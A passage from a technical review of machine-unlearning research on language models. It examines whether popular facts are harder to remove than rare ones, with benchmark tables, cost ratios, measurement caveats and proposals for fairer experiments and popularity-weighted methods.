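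Gemma-7B gives clearer evidence that popular facts are harder to remove, though with a similar problem. Before unlearning, it scored 0.91 on popular facts and 0.46 on rare ones. Gradient ascent lowered these scores to 0.85 and 0.25, and NPO lowered them to 0.87 and 0.32. When popular facts were the target, retained knowledge stayed at about 0.5 under both methods, so unlearning at this strength had hardly affected the model. RMU lowered the score on popular facts to 0.74, but retained knowledge fell from 0.50 to 0.32.

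### Did unlearning improve recall?

Borisiuk and colleagues used DUET to compare the same facts with and without extra training. They used LLaMA-3.1-8B as Meta released it, which they call pretrained, and a version they trained with LoRA on all 28,600 DUET questions. They had kept only questions that the released model could answer approximately, so both versions had facts to unlearn.

Borisiuk and colleagues reported only ROUGE-L scores for these experiments in an earlier preprint. The version published by the Association for Computational Linguistics adds ratings from a DeepSeek language model, which compared each answer with the reference. The next table gives the ROUGE-L score, then the judged accuracy, on the facts to be removed.

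| Model and target facts | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, rare | 0.691 / 0.584 | 0.476 / 0.368 | 0.465 / 0.358 | 0.450 / 0.349 |
| Pretrained, popular | 0.766 / 0.915 | 0.918 / 0.804 | 0.908 / 0.817 | 0.922 / 0.793 |
| Fine-tuned, rare | 0.987 / 0.773 | 0.350 / 0.507 | 0.756 / 0.572 | 0.428 / 0.521 |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 0.935 / 0.862 | 0.206 / 0.261 | 0.220 / 0.254 | 0.364 / 0.276 |

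On popular facts in the pretrained model, gradient ascent raised ROUGE-L from 0.766 to 0.918 but lowered judged accuracy from 0.915 to 0.804. The other two methods had the same effect. Borisiuk and colleagues interpret the rise in ROUGE-L as "relearning" and suggest that unlearning acted as more practice on familiar facts. The fall in judged accuracy doesn't support this interpretation.

A change in wording could explain both movements. Suppose the reference answer is "France". Before unlearning, a model might answer "the French Republic", which scores zero for word overlap but would be accepted by a judge. Afterwards, it might answer "France, Germany", which contains the reference word but is wrong. These replies are invented, but fluency ratings fell from 0.899 to 0.742 under gradient ascent, which fits the idea that the answers became less natural.

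Fine-tuning alone had a similar effect. It raised ROUGE-L on popular facts from 0.766 to 0.935 but lowered judged accuracy from 0.915 to 0.862, so a closer match with the reference wording does not necessarily mean better knowledge. Relearning would also be surprising under gradient ascent, because its loss has no term that rewards the right answer.

The judge is also imperfect. The fine-tuned model's answers to the retained questions matched the references almost word for word (ROUGE-L 0.990), but the judge rated their accuracy at only 0.862. It may have made mistakes or marked down very short answers. Changes in its ratings for similar answers are probably more reliable than the ratings themselves.

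Borisiuk and colleagues also measured the change in the log-probability of the right answers, defined as the value after unlearning minus the value before. The results are confusing because every reported change is positive, which would mean that unlearning made all the answers more probable on average, including those of the fine-tuned model whose ROUGE-L score had dropped from 0.935 to 0.206. The values are more likely to be decreases. If so, gradient ascent reduced the typical probability of a popular answer in the pretrained model by a factor of about 48, which would be strong evidence against relearning.

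The ranks of the right answers among all possible next tokens are easier to interpret. In the pretrained model, gradient ascent moved rare answers from an average rank of 9 to 230, and popular ones only from 34 to 42. A few very poor ranks can dominate such averages, but this result fits the judge's ratings. Gradient ascent weakened the model's recall of popular facts somewhat, and of rare facts more.

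### The order reverses after fine-tuning

In the pretrained LLaMA model, both measures fell further for rare facts than for popular ones. Gradient ascent lowered judged accuracy by 0.216 for rare facts and 0.111 for popular ones. After fine-tuning, the drops were 0.266 for rare facts and 0.601 for popular ones. Both comparisons used the same model, facts and unlearning method, so the extra training must have changed which group was easier to suppress.

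It also changed which removal did more harm. These are the scores on 500 retained questions about cities, again with ROUGE-L first and judged accuracy second.

| Model and target facts | Before | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, rare | 0.871 / 0.839 | 0.717 / 0.670 | 0.779 / 0.747 | 0.790 / 0.745 |
| Pretrained, popular | 0.871 / 0.839 | 0.864 / 0.752 | 0.884 / 0.760 | 0.888 / 0.823 |
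| Fine-tuned, rare | 0.990 / 0.862 | 0.931 / 0.842 | 0.987 / 0.853 | 0.944 / 0.828 |
| Fine-tuned, popular | 0.990 / 0.862 | 0.733 / 0.555 | 0.760 / 0.588 | 0.849 / 0.683 |

Removing popular facts did more damage in the fine-tuned model, while removing rare facts did more damage in the pretrained one. In all these comparisons, removing the group whose scores fell further also caused more damage to the knowledge the model was meant to keep. Popular facts therefore don't appear inherently more damaging to remove. These scores alone are not enough to determine how much damage each unit of forgetting causes.

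One possible reason for the large drop in the fine-tuned model is that many popular questions share an answer. DUET can count a fact about a little-known town as popular because the town's country is famous, so a few country names may recur often in the popular group. Each unlearning step that makes "France" less likely as the answer for one town would also make it less likely for others, including towns in the retain set. Counting the different answers in each forget set would show whether this is plausible. It could not be the whole explanation, because the same facts were hard to remove from the pretrained model.

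Borisiuk and colleagues checked that the pattern did not depend on LoRA by fine-tuning all the model's weights and using LoRA only for unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered the score on popular facts from 0.998 to 0.439 but left the score on rare facts at 0.991. At twice the learning rate, the scores dropped to 0.008 for popular facts and 0.369 for rare ones. NPO had almost no effect on either group at the lower rate. At the higher rate, popular facts again ended lower, at 0.214 compared with 0.312 for rare facts.

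The results also hold in part for other topics. In runs on 500 facts from several topics, the fine-tuned model scored between 0.46 and 0.48 on popular targets and between 0.65 and 0.67 on rare ones. The pretrained model scored higher on popular targets (0.69 to 0.72) than on rare ones (0.53 to 0.60). Borisiuk and colleagues say that popular facts degraded more in both models, but only the fine-tuned model's scores support this. Without the starting scores, we also can't tell how far each group fell.

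### Another model and another method

Results for Gemma-7B in DUET do not follow the same order. In the pretrained version, gradient ascent lowered ROUGE-L from 0.698 to 0.032 on popular facts and from 0.515 to 0.267 on rare ones. Popular facts showed no sign of relearning, and judged accuracy on them also fell, from 0.561 to 0.148. On rare facts, judged accuracy rose from 0.212 to 0.369 even though ROUGE-L fell. This is the reverse of the conflict between the two measures in LLaMA, and it is likewise not enough to show that Gemma had learned the rare facts.

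The fine-tuned Gemma model gave different results again. Gradient difference and NPO left popular facts at 0.965 and 0.961, but lowered rare ones from 0.973 to 0.342 and 0.298. Only gradient ascent suppressed the popular facts, reducing them to zero, but it also cut retained knowledge from 0.923 to 0.315. Borisiuk and colleagues describe Gemma's overall pattern as similar to LLaMA's, but the scores at this learning rate differ in most of the comparisons relevant here. Judging by their curves, Qwen-2.5-7B behaved more like LLaMA.

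They also tested UNDIAL, a method that trains a model towards an adjusted version of its own output probabilities. Its results are some of the clearest evidence in DUET that popular facts are harder to remove. At the learning rate used in the tables above, UNDIAL lowered the fine-tuned LLaMA model's ROUGE-L score from 0.987 to 0.648 on rare facts, but only from 0.935 to 0.865 on popular ones. Scores on retained facts were 0.987 and 0.998 respectively. In the pretrained model, the score fell from 0.691 to 0.562 on rare facts and from 0.766 to 0.753 on popular ones, with scores on retained facts close to 0.89 in both cases.

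The same fine-tuned model lost popular facts more readily than less popular ones under gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO, but retained them better under UNDIAL. Borisiuk and colleagues cite UNDIAL as confirmation that the effect of popularity carries over to a different kind of method. Popularity does still have an effect under UNDIAL, but in the opposite direction.

The same method can give opposite results on the two benchmarks. Gradient difference left popular facts at 0.998 when the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model unlearned 10 per cent of UNLamb, but lowered them to 0.220 on fine-tuned DUET. The DUET experiment used different facts, fewer of them, and a lower learning rate, and it may have weighted the retain loss differently, so it is risky to treat a result from either benchmark as a general property of the method.

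### Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge

Most unlearning tests, including TOFU, involve removing facts that researchers have just taught a model. *PULSE* (2025) questions whether results from such tests apply to knowledge from pretraining. It tests the removal of each kind of knowledge separately in models that process both images and text, using celebrities the model already recognises to test pretrained knowledge.

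In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed knowledge of real people and landmarks from two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They also fine-tuned the models on invented people and landmarks and removed those with the same settings. Under NPO, performance dropped sharply within one epoch on the invented subjects but declined much more slowly on the real ones. The gap was smaller when they averaged eight methods, because some methods barely removed anything and others made the model collapse.

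In DUET, gradient ascent also had a larger effect on popular facts after fine-tuning, lowering judged accuracy by 0.601, compared with 0.111 without fine-tuning. For rare facts, the size of the difference depends on the measure. ROUGE-L fell by 0.637 in the fine-tuned model and 0.215 in the pretrained one, while judged accuracy fell by 0.266 and 0.216 respectively. Fine-tuning may therefore appear to help unlearning partly because it makes answers match the reference wording, and unlearning then disrupts that match.

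The two experiments have complementary weaknesses. Chew and colleagues compare real subjects with invented ones, which have far fewer connections to the rest of a model's knowledge. Their result could come from this isolation as much as from the stage at which the model learned the facts. DUET uses the same facts in both conditions, but its fine-tuned model had already learned them in pretraining, so the experiment tests reinforced rather than entirely new knowledge.

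#### A bound on the cost of removal

Chew and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. If a model acquired a fact only through fine-tuning, going back to the weights from before that step removes the fact at no cost compared with the earlier model. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier version to return to. They show that under certain assumptions, removing it must reduce performance on other knowledge by at least

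$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

Here $\gamma$ is how far the score for the target fact has to fall. $K$ limits how quickly that score can change as the weights move, so they must move at least $\gamma/K$. The constant $\varepsilon_0$ limits how much other knowledge could improve at first, and $\mu$ sets a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. The minimum damage to other knowledge is positive as long as $\varepsilon_0$ is less than $\mu\gamma/(2K)$. For example, with $K = 1$, $\mu = 2$, $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, it is $0.25 - 0.05 = 0.20$.

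The argument depends heavily on the penalty, which assumes that moving the weights far enough in any direction harms other knowledge. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. A model with billions of weights may have many directions in which the target fact changes and most other knowledge does not. If so, the minimum harm to other knowledge could be close to zero. The formula is better read as describing what follows if knowledge is thoroughly entangled than as evidence that it is.

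The bound also does not imply a large difference between popular and rare facts. If the score is the log-probability of the answer, lowering a popular answer from 0.99 to 0.01 requires a $\gamma$ of 4.60, and lowering a rarer one from 0.70 to 0.01 requires 4.25. With the other constants equal, the first term of the bound is only about 17 per cent larger for the popular answer. Any bigger difference would have to come from $\mu$ or $K$, for example because popular facts are more entangled with other knowledge, but Chew and colleagues did not test the effect of popularity.

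#### Teaching facts before removing them

Borisiuk and colleagues recommend briefly fine-tuning a model on the facts before unlearning them, because they found that this made forgetting smoother and kept scores on retained data 10 to 50 per cent higher. The scores above are consistent with this for rare facts. After gradient ascent, the fine-tuned model had a ROUGE-L score of 0.931 on retained questions, compared with 0.717 for the pretrained model. For popular facts, the fine-tuned model scored lower than the pretrained one (0.733 compared with 0.864), but it had also forgotten much more.

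The recommendation has a practical drawback when the target is private or hazardous, because it means training the model on the material that somebody wants removed. Wu and colleagues advise developers who can plan ahead to use several paraphrases of each fact in the original fine-tuning, and separate texts for facts that might later need removal. Neither step helps with facts a model has already learned from the web.

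The difference between pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge also affects how to interpret UNLamb's results. Fine-tuning supplied nearly all of the model's recall of rare facts but only about half of its recall of popular ones. If fine-tuned facts are easier to remove, the rare facts would look easier to remove than if the model had learned them in pretraining. This could partly explain why popular facts were harder to remove under gradient difference and RMU, but it cannot explain why rare facts survived better under gradient ascent and NPO.

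## Why the verdict depends on how removal is measured

Popular facts can look harder to unlearn than less popular ones, easier, or equally hard, depending on what researchers calculate, how they question the model and what they want the model to be like afterwards. Sometimes a single set of published scores supports all three conclusions.

### The cost of each unit of forgetting

When Borisiuk and colleagues used gradient ascent to remove a tenth of UNLamb's facts from the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA model, popular facts fell further than rare ones, but so did the knowledge the model should have kept. Dividing the loss by the amount of forgetting combines the two results:

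$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{retained score before} - \text{retained score after}}{\text{target score before} - \text{target score after}}$$

Borisiuk and colleagues do not report this ratio, but it follows from their ROUGE-L scores by subtraction and division.

| Method | Target facts | Loss of retained knowledge | Drop in target score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Rare | 0.122 | 0.336 | 0.36 |
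| Gradient ascent | Popular | 0.580 | 0.809 | 0.72 |
| NPO | Rare | 0.053 | 0.206 | 0.26 |
| NPO | Popular | 0.158 | 0.589 | 0.27 |
| RMU | Rare | 0.367 | 0.243 | 1.51 |
| RMU | Popular | 0.393 | 0.118 | 3.33 |

Popular facts were about twice as hard to remove as rare ones with gradient ascent and RMU, but almost equally hard with NPO. The ratio of difficulty between popular and rare facts is meaningless for gradient difference, because the score on popular facts fell by only 0.002.

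The measured loss of other knowledge also depends on what the researchers test. The next table repeats the calculation for retained questions that share a subject or an answer with the target facts, and for HellaSwag, the test of common sense.

| Test of other knowledge | Gradient ascent, rare | Gradient ascent, popular | NPO, rare | NPO, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All retained questions | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
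| Shared subject | 0.43 | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Shared answer | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| HellaSwag | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.07 |

Per unit of forgetting, removing popular facts lowers accuracy more on the shared-subject questions, while removing rare facts lowers it more on the shared-answer questions and HellaSwag. The HellaSwag score fell by 0.031 to 0.039 in all four runs, so most of that loss may come from the training procedure rather than from which facts were removed. Popular facts have a lower ratio of HellaSwag loss to forgetting because the loss is nearly fixed and more forgetting occurs when they are removed.

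Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, also found that the measured damage depends on which retained questions are tested. They made a 3-billion-parameter Llama model unlearn the 1986 Challenger disaster. After NPO with a simple training set, the general-knowledge score fell only from 86 to 85 per cent, but the score on other facts about the same space shuttle fell from 44 to 16 per cent.

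### Why one ratio is not enough

The collateral damage per unit of forgetting can rise as unlearning proceeds, so a ratio from one setting is weaker evidence than a whole trade-off curve. When Borisiuk and colleagues removed the rarest 15 per cent of facts by gradient ascent, the ratio was 0.16 at the lowest learning rate and 1.00 at twice that rate. In the 10 per cent runs, gradient ascent pushed popular facts much further than rare ones, which could account for part of their higher ratio. Under NPO, popular facts fell almost three times as far as rare ones at the same ratio, so stopping earlier might have given popular facts the lower ratio.

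A trade-off curve removes this problem by comparing the groups at the same amount of forgetting. For a group of facts $g$ and a required drop $d$ in the target score, the curve gives the smallest loss that any setting $h$ can achieve:

$$C_g(d) = \min_h \big\{\text{loss}_g(h) : \text{drop}_g(h) \ge d\big\}$$

*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) traces such curves by varying the weight of the retain loss.

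UNLamb's 15 per cent runs allow a rough version of this comparison, since they cover four methods at three learning rates each. Among settings that achieve a drop of at least 0.5, gradient difference at the highest learning rate lowers the retained score least for rare facts, by 0.262. For popular facts, gradient ascent at the lowest rate lowers it least, by 0.148. Removing popular facts therefore lowers the retained score less when the best available setting is used for each group. Borisiuk and colleagues recommend these same settings for a forget set of this size, although they conclude overall that popular facts are harder to remove.

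The comparison is fragile. Gradient ascent left the rare facts at 0.941 with the lowest learning rate and 0.021 with the next one up, so a rate between the two might have removed half of them with less damage to the model. Each point also comes from a single run.

### Unequal starting scores

If a model knows 90 per cent of one group of facts and 45 per cent of another, equal drops do not represent equal forgetting. Borisiuk and colleagues' RMU results for Gemma-7B show how much this matters:

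| Target facts | Before | After | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 30% |
| Popular | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 19% |

Popular facts had the larger absolute drop in score, but rare facts lost a larger share of their original score. The absolute drop helps estimate how many answers a user can no longer get. The relative drop is a better guide to whether a known fact survives, and Krishnan and colleagues plot their target scores this way. However, the relative drop is unstable when the starting score is low. A model that starts at 0.05 can lose 40 per cent of its score when two answers in a hundred change.

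Training the model on all the facts beforehand makes the starting scores for popular and rare facts more similar, but the model then knows the rare facts mostly from fine-tuning. Researchers could instead test only facts that the model already answers correctly in several wordings, so that absolute and relative drops in score would be nearly equal. However, obscure facts that a model recalls reliably are probably unusual among obscure facts, so this selection would change what "rare" means.

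### One learning rate for both groups

Both research groups tuned their settings on popular and rare facts together, then used the same settings for each kind of fact. This is realistic if a developer receives one mixed list of facts to remove, but it does not show how hard each kind would be to remove with settings chosen for it.

When gradient difference was run on 15 per cent of UNLamb at the middle learning rate, the comparison between popular and rare facts depended on the measure. Popular facts fell to 0.209 and rare ones to 0.569, so popular facts look easier to remove. Removing them also looks more harmful, because retained knowledge fell to 0.562 in the popular run and 0.772 in the rare one. But the loss of retained knowledge per unit of forgetting was 0.54 in both runs, so the groups look the same by that measure. Both groups may follow a similar trade-off between forgetting and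 retention, with the shared learning rate moving popular facts further along it.

### Differences besides popularity

UNLamb's popular and rare forget sets contain the same number of facts, but Borisiuk and colleagues did not match them by relation or answer length. If the sets differ in their mix of relations, the comparison cannot separate the effect of popularity from the effect of how easy the answers are to guess.

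Answer length affects both unlearning and scoring. The log-probability of an answer is the sum over its tokens:

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If each token has a probability of 0.9, a four-token answer has a probability of 0.66 and a one-token answer has a probability of 0.9. Gradient ascent also uses a loss summed over four tokens instead of one, unless the researchers average it. ROUGE-L can give partial credit for a two-word name, but not for a one-word answer.

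*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) checks for this problem. It proposes a measure of unlearning difficulty based on circuits, the parts of a network's computation that produce an answer, and reports that the measure does not simply track length or particular words. A study of popularity needs the same kind of check.

Recurring answers also complicate the measurement. About 18 per cent of UNLamb's retained questions (about 1,660) share an answer with the rare targets, and about 19 per cent (about 1,760) share one with the popular targets, so the overlap is similar for both groups. These totals do not measure how often answers repeat within each forget set.

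Comparing only the extremes doesn't show how resistance to removal changes between them. Borisiuk and colleagues never try to remove facts from the middle of UNLamb's popularity ranking, and Krishnan and colleagues use the middle third of their facts as the retain set. Resistance could rise steadily with frequency, jump at some point or peak in the middle. Mistakes in the popularity labels also add noise.

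The small number of runs makes the results even less certain. UNLamb uses one random seed. Krishnan and colleagues use three, which still gives a wide 95 per cent confidence interval, about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average. Random variation matters particularly near an abrupt fall in scores, where a slightly different order of examples could decide whether a group keeps or loses most of its score.

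The number of facts also limits how precisely two groups can be compared. If a model answers half the questions correctly in each of two groups of 100, the difference between the groups has a standard error of seven percentage points. With 1,160 facts in each group, the standard error falls to two points.

### Questions, completions and true-or-false tests

To answer a question, the model must produce the answer with little help. A completion prompt supplies some of the surrounding text, and a true-or-false test supplies the answer itself. Krishnan and colleagues treat biography completion as an upper limit on question answering because they do not expect a model to answer questions about details it cannot complete.

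The choice of test can create or hide a difference between popular and rare facts. Suppose, for example, that the log-odds of the right answer, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, start at 4 for a popular fact and 1 for a rare one. A completion prompt adds 2, and unlearning subtracts the same amount from both.

| Fact and stage | Probability of the right answer to a question | Probability of the right completion |
|---|---|---|
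| Popular, before unlearning | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Popular, after subtracting 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Popular, after subtracting 5 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Rare, before unlearning | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Rare, after subtracting 2 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Rare, after subtracting 5 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

Suppose also that the model answers correctly whenever the probability is above 0.5. After the weaker unlearning, only the rare fact seems to be gone when the model is tested with questions, but the model can still complete both facts. After the stronger unlearning, it fails both questions but can still complete the popular fact. Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern in their biographies, where frequency mattered for completions but hardly for questions. The popular fact in the example was no more resistant to unlearning than the rare one, but its probability started further above the threshold.

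The choice of test matters for real facts because Calderon and colleagues found that models often store rare facts without recalling them. After a small change, a model may fail an ordinary question about such a fact, so the fact seems forgotten even though the model could still complete a passage about it.

Leaving the subject's name out of a question also affects popular and rare facts differently. *ShadowBench* (2026) reports that on such questions even GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lose more than 20 per cent accuracy on niche entities, while connections to well-known entities are more robust. These models had undergone no unlearning, so if popular facts survive unlearning better than rare ones on such questions, researchers need to subtract the gap that existed before.

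#### Asking the same fact in several directions

Peleg and colleagues built a test called SUITE with three kinds of question. A direct question about the Challenger disaster asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question asks which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. An indirect question asks how long into the flight the disaster of January 1986 happened, without naming Challenger. The test includes 15 variants of each kind of question for each of the topic's 25 facts. A fact counts as forgotten only if no variant reveals it.

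They first trained the model to forget using direct questions alone. The table gives the share of facts it still revealed.

| Method | Direct questions | Direct or indirect | Reverse questions | Any question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 92% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 12% | 8% | 16% |
| NPO | 16% | 28% | 92% | 96% |
| RMU | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |

NPO and RMU seem to work well when researchers ask only direct questions, but to fail almost completely when they ask all three kinds. When Peleg and colleagues added reverse questions to the training data, the share of facts revealed by at least one question fell to 12 per cent for NPO but stayed at 100 per cent for RMU.

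The reverse questions may exaggerate how much survives, because the answer to all of them is the topic. A model that still gives "Challenger" for any question about a shuttle accident could pass all 25 without remembering the details. The rule that one revealing answer is enough also gives the model many chances to guess. If each variant had an independent 5 per cent chance of a lucky answer, the model would pass at least one of 15 variants 54 per cent of the time. Lucky guesses would affect the results for famous answers most.

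SUITE's four topics, which include the Salem witch trials and Britney Spears's conservatorship, differ in how closely they connect to other knowledge. Peleg and colleagues did not design them to compare popular and rare facts.

#### Scoring the same answers differently

The scoring rule can also change the result, as the conflict between ROUGE-L and the judge in DUET showed. For UNLamb, Borisiuk and colleagues avoided language-model judges because they are expensive and inconsistent, but calculated BERTScore, which uses a language model's internal representations to compare the meaning of two texts. RMU lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's ROUGE-L score on rare facts from 0.969 to 0.726, but BERTScore stayed at 0.41, so by that measure RMU had removed nothing.

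The measured damage to other abilities also depends on the prompt format. Krishnan and colleagues found that answers deteriorated more when the prompt contained no worked examples than when it did. Some of the apparent damage may therefore be that the model has become less able to respond in the expected form.

### Knowledge that survives unlearning

A model can fail every question and still carry information about the answers. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained small decoders to read answers from the hidden states of unlearned models, and recovered a substantial amount of information that the models no longer produced in their normal output. They also prove that hidden states can keep information that is missing from the output, because the last step of the network can ignore the direction that carries it.

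Light retraining can also bring answers back. Reisizadeh and colleagues observed this with existing methods, and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports rapid recovery after gradient ascent, NPO and refusal training on TOFU. Some of this recovery could be new learning, since the test trains the model on the forget set again. Distinguishing new learning from recovered knowledge requires a comparison with a model that never saw the forget set, and *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* uses such a model as its reference.

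These experiments use TOFU, WMDP and MUSE (a benchmark of news articles and books). None sorts its facts by popularity, so the results do not show whether popular facts remain in hidden states more often or return faster than less popular ones. The closest evidence is Krishnan and colleagues' biography test, but it relies on the models' output.

Any comparison of hidden states would need its own controls, because a decoder might learn to give the most common answer for each relation. Famous answers would then appear to have survived unlearning even if they had not.

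### Removing documents or removing a fact

Researchers also disagree about what a successfully unlearned model should be like. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that researchers use "unlearning" for two different goals. Untraining removes the influence of particular training examples. Unlearning, in their narrower sense, removes a whole concept or behaviour, including what the model learned about it from examples outside the forget set.

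Let $A(D)$ be the model that results from training on the data $D$, and let $U$ be the procedure that changes it. The forget set is $S$, and $S_{\text{full}}$ contains every training example of the concept. The two goals are

$$\text{untraining: } U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S)$$

$$\text{unlearning: } U(A(D), S, D) \approx A(D \setminus S_{\text{full}})$$

The sign $\approx$ means that the two procedures produce models with nearly the same probabilities, allowing for randomness in training. For untraining, a standard definition requires, for every set $R$ of possible weights,

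$$\Pr[A(D \setminus S) \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[U(A(D), S, D) \in R] + \delta$$

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ demand a closer match, and a perfect match has both at zero.

Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate the difference with a dataset of shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star. After perfect untraining, the model still classifies the circles correctly, because it can learn about circles from the many others in the data. It gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. After unlearning the concept "circle or star", it gets them all wrong.

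A popular fact is like the circles. Let $r(n)$ be the chance that a model recalls a fact after training on $n$ documents about it. Removing the influence of $k$ documents should lower recall by $r(n)-r(n-k)$, while removing the fact should lower it by $r(n)-r(0)$. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy was ten points higher for each tenfold increase in documents. If that relationship is causal, deleting 9,000 of 10,000 documents would lower accuracy by only about ten points.

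For a fact in a single document, $k = n = 1$ and the two goals coincide. How far apart they are therefore depends on the fact's popularity. *DUSK* (2025), a benchmark for removing documents, tests for untraining in this sense. A method passes only if it preserves facts that other documents still support and removes those found only in the deleted document.

Popular facts can be the easiest case when the goal is untraining, as typical images were for Zhao and colleagues, but they can require the largest change when the goal is unlearning. Saying that popular facts are harder to unlearn is therefore incomplete without specifying the goal.

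The goal also determines which tests are suitable. A membership inference test, which is meant to detect whether a particular text was in the training data, suits a request to delete someone's records. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that it is the wrong test for dangerous knowledge, because a model can pass it and still retain the same information from other texts.

Removing a popular fact is also difficult because nobody has a complete list of the texts that state or imply it. Triantafillou and colleagues limit their definition to concepts for which researchers can identify a meaningful set of training examples. They exclude general abilities such as detecting edges in images, which a model can learn from almost any example. The capital of France is harder to trace to particular examples than a private phone number, but easier than such an ability.

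### Guessing a famous answer

Even a model trained without any text that names the French capital might say "Paris", because it is the French city that other texts mention most. If so, a score of zero is the wrong target, because reaching it would require making the model worse than one that never learned the fact.

Researchers can adjust for this if they know the score $g$ that a model would get by guessing:

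$$\text{share of knowledge remaining} = \frac{\text{score after} - g}{\text{score before} - g}$$

The next table uses invented scores for questions about continents, whose answers are easy to guess, and questions about video game publishers. Both kinds come from Krishnan and colleagues' mixed set.

| Questions | Before | After | Guessing score | Remaining, unadjusted | Remaining, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
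| Continents of well-known countries | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 41% | 15% |
| Publishers of obscure games | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 33% | 31% |

Without the adjustment, the popular facts seem to have survived better. With it, the rare ones have.

The question format also determines how well a model can score by guessing. *Unlearning That Lasts* notes that many TOFU questions are yes-or-no, so a model that has forgotten everything can still get half of them right.

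### A fairer test

A better experiment would start with a model whose training corpus is public. Researchers would choose facts from perhaps five frequency bands instead of two extremes, and keep only those for which the model answers correctly across several wordings of the question. They would match the bands on relation, answer length, starting probability and the number of other questions with the same answer. With 1,000 facts in each band, the experiment could detect a difference of about four percentage points between two bands.

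Every band would need the same retain set, containing facts from all five bands. The results of Wu and colleagues suggest that a retain set from one band could favour some targets over others. Tests for collateral damage should cover facts closely related to the targets, distant subjects and general abilities, with a separate score for each.

The researchers would then run each method on every band over a range of retain weights and learning rates, and compare the curves at equal levels of forgetting. At least five random seeds, each with a new draw of facts, would help separate real differences from chance variation between runs. They should choose the settings on one set of facts and report results on another, since picking the best of many noisy runs makes every curve look better than it is.

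Researchers would need to check each fact with a question, a completion, an indirect question and a true-or-false test that includes false statements, both before and after unlearning. Tests for surviving knowledge should use the same matched bands.

An experiment with real facts would still lack a reference model, because retraining a large model without every text about Paris is impractical. A parallel experiment with invented facts could provide one. Researchers could plant each fact 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 times in the training data, separately vary how many other facts it connects to, and train a second model without any of the invented facts. The second model would provide the score achievable by guessing and the target for unlearning. Researchers would also need to compare it with the unlearned model fact by fact, because two models with the same average score can get different facts right.

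## Methods that adjust removal to how well a fact is known

If popular facts need different treatment from rare ones, a method that adjusts for popularity should work better than one that treats every fact alike. Krishnan and colleagues end their study by calling for such data-dependent methods. A developer could set how strongly to remove each fact based on a popularity label or the model's behaviour, or could keep the fact out of the training text.

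### Setting the strength from popularity

*The More Popular, The Harder to Forget* (2026) proposes AdaPop. According to a machine-generated summary of the paper, AdaPop uses sitelinks or a judge model's score to decide how strongly to forget each fact, uses a controller to balance forgetting against retention, and cuts leakage on paraphrased questions fivefold. Because these claims are secondhand, the equations below describe the general technique, not AdaPop's own formulas.

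A simple version gives each forget fact $i$ a weight $w_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\ell_f(y_i \mid x_i;\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\ell_r(y \mid x;\theta)\big], \qquad w_i = e^{\kappa(s_i - 1/2)}$$

Here $s_i$ is the fact's popularity rank, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and $\kappa$ sets how strongly popularity affects the weight. With $\kappa = 1$, the most popular fact gets a weight of 1.65 and the least popular 0.61, a ratio of 2.7. A judge that scores facts as −1, 0 or 1, like the one Borisiuk and colleagues used, would allow only three weights.

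The right weight ratio is hard to choose. In the earlier gradient ascent example, the popular answer started at a probability of 0.99 and took about 1,050 steps to fall to 0.10, while the other answer started at 0.70 and took about 50. Giving the popular answer 20 times the weight would bring both to 0.10 at about the same time. But if the popular answer had started at 0.95, it would have taken only 240 steps, and the right ratio would have been 4.6. Page views and sitelinks don't show whether an answer starts at 0.95 or 0.99, so weights based on them will often be several times too large or too small.

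A fixed weight also stays high after the model has forgotten the fact. At a probability of 0.10, gradient ascent already pushes at close to its maximum strength, and a weight of 20 multiplies that push when it mainly damages other knowledge. NPO would be safer to combine with such weights because its push fades as the answer becomes less probable.

If every fact in the forget set is popular, the weights do something different. Multiplying all of them by a constant $c$ gives

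$$c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = c\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \frac{\lambda}{c}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\right)$$

Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel the factor outside the brackets, leaving a smaller retain weight. The smaller weight increases forgetting but also collateral damage. Lowering $\lambda$ would give the same result without a popularity score.

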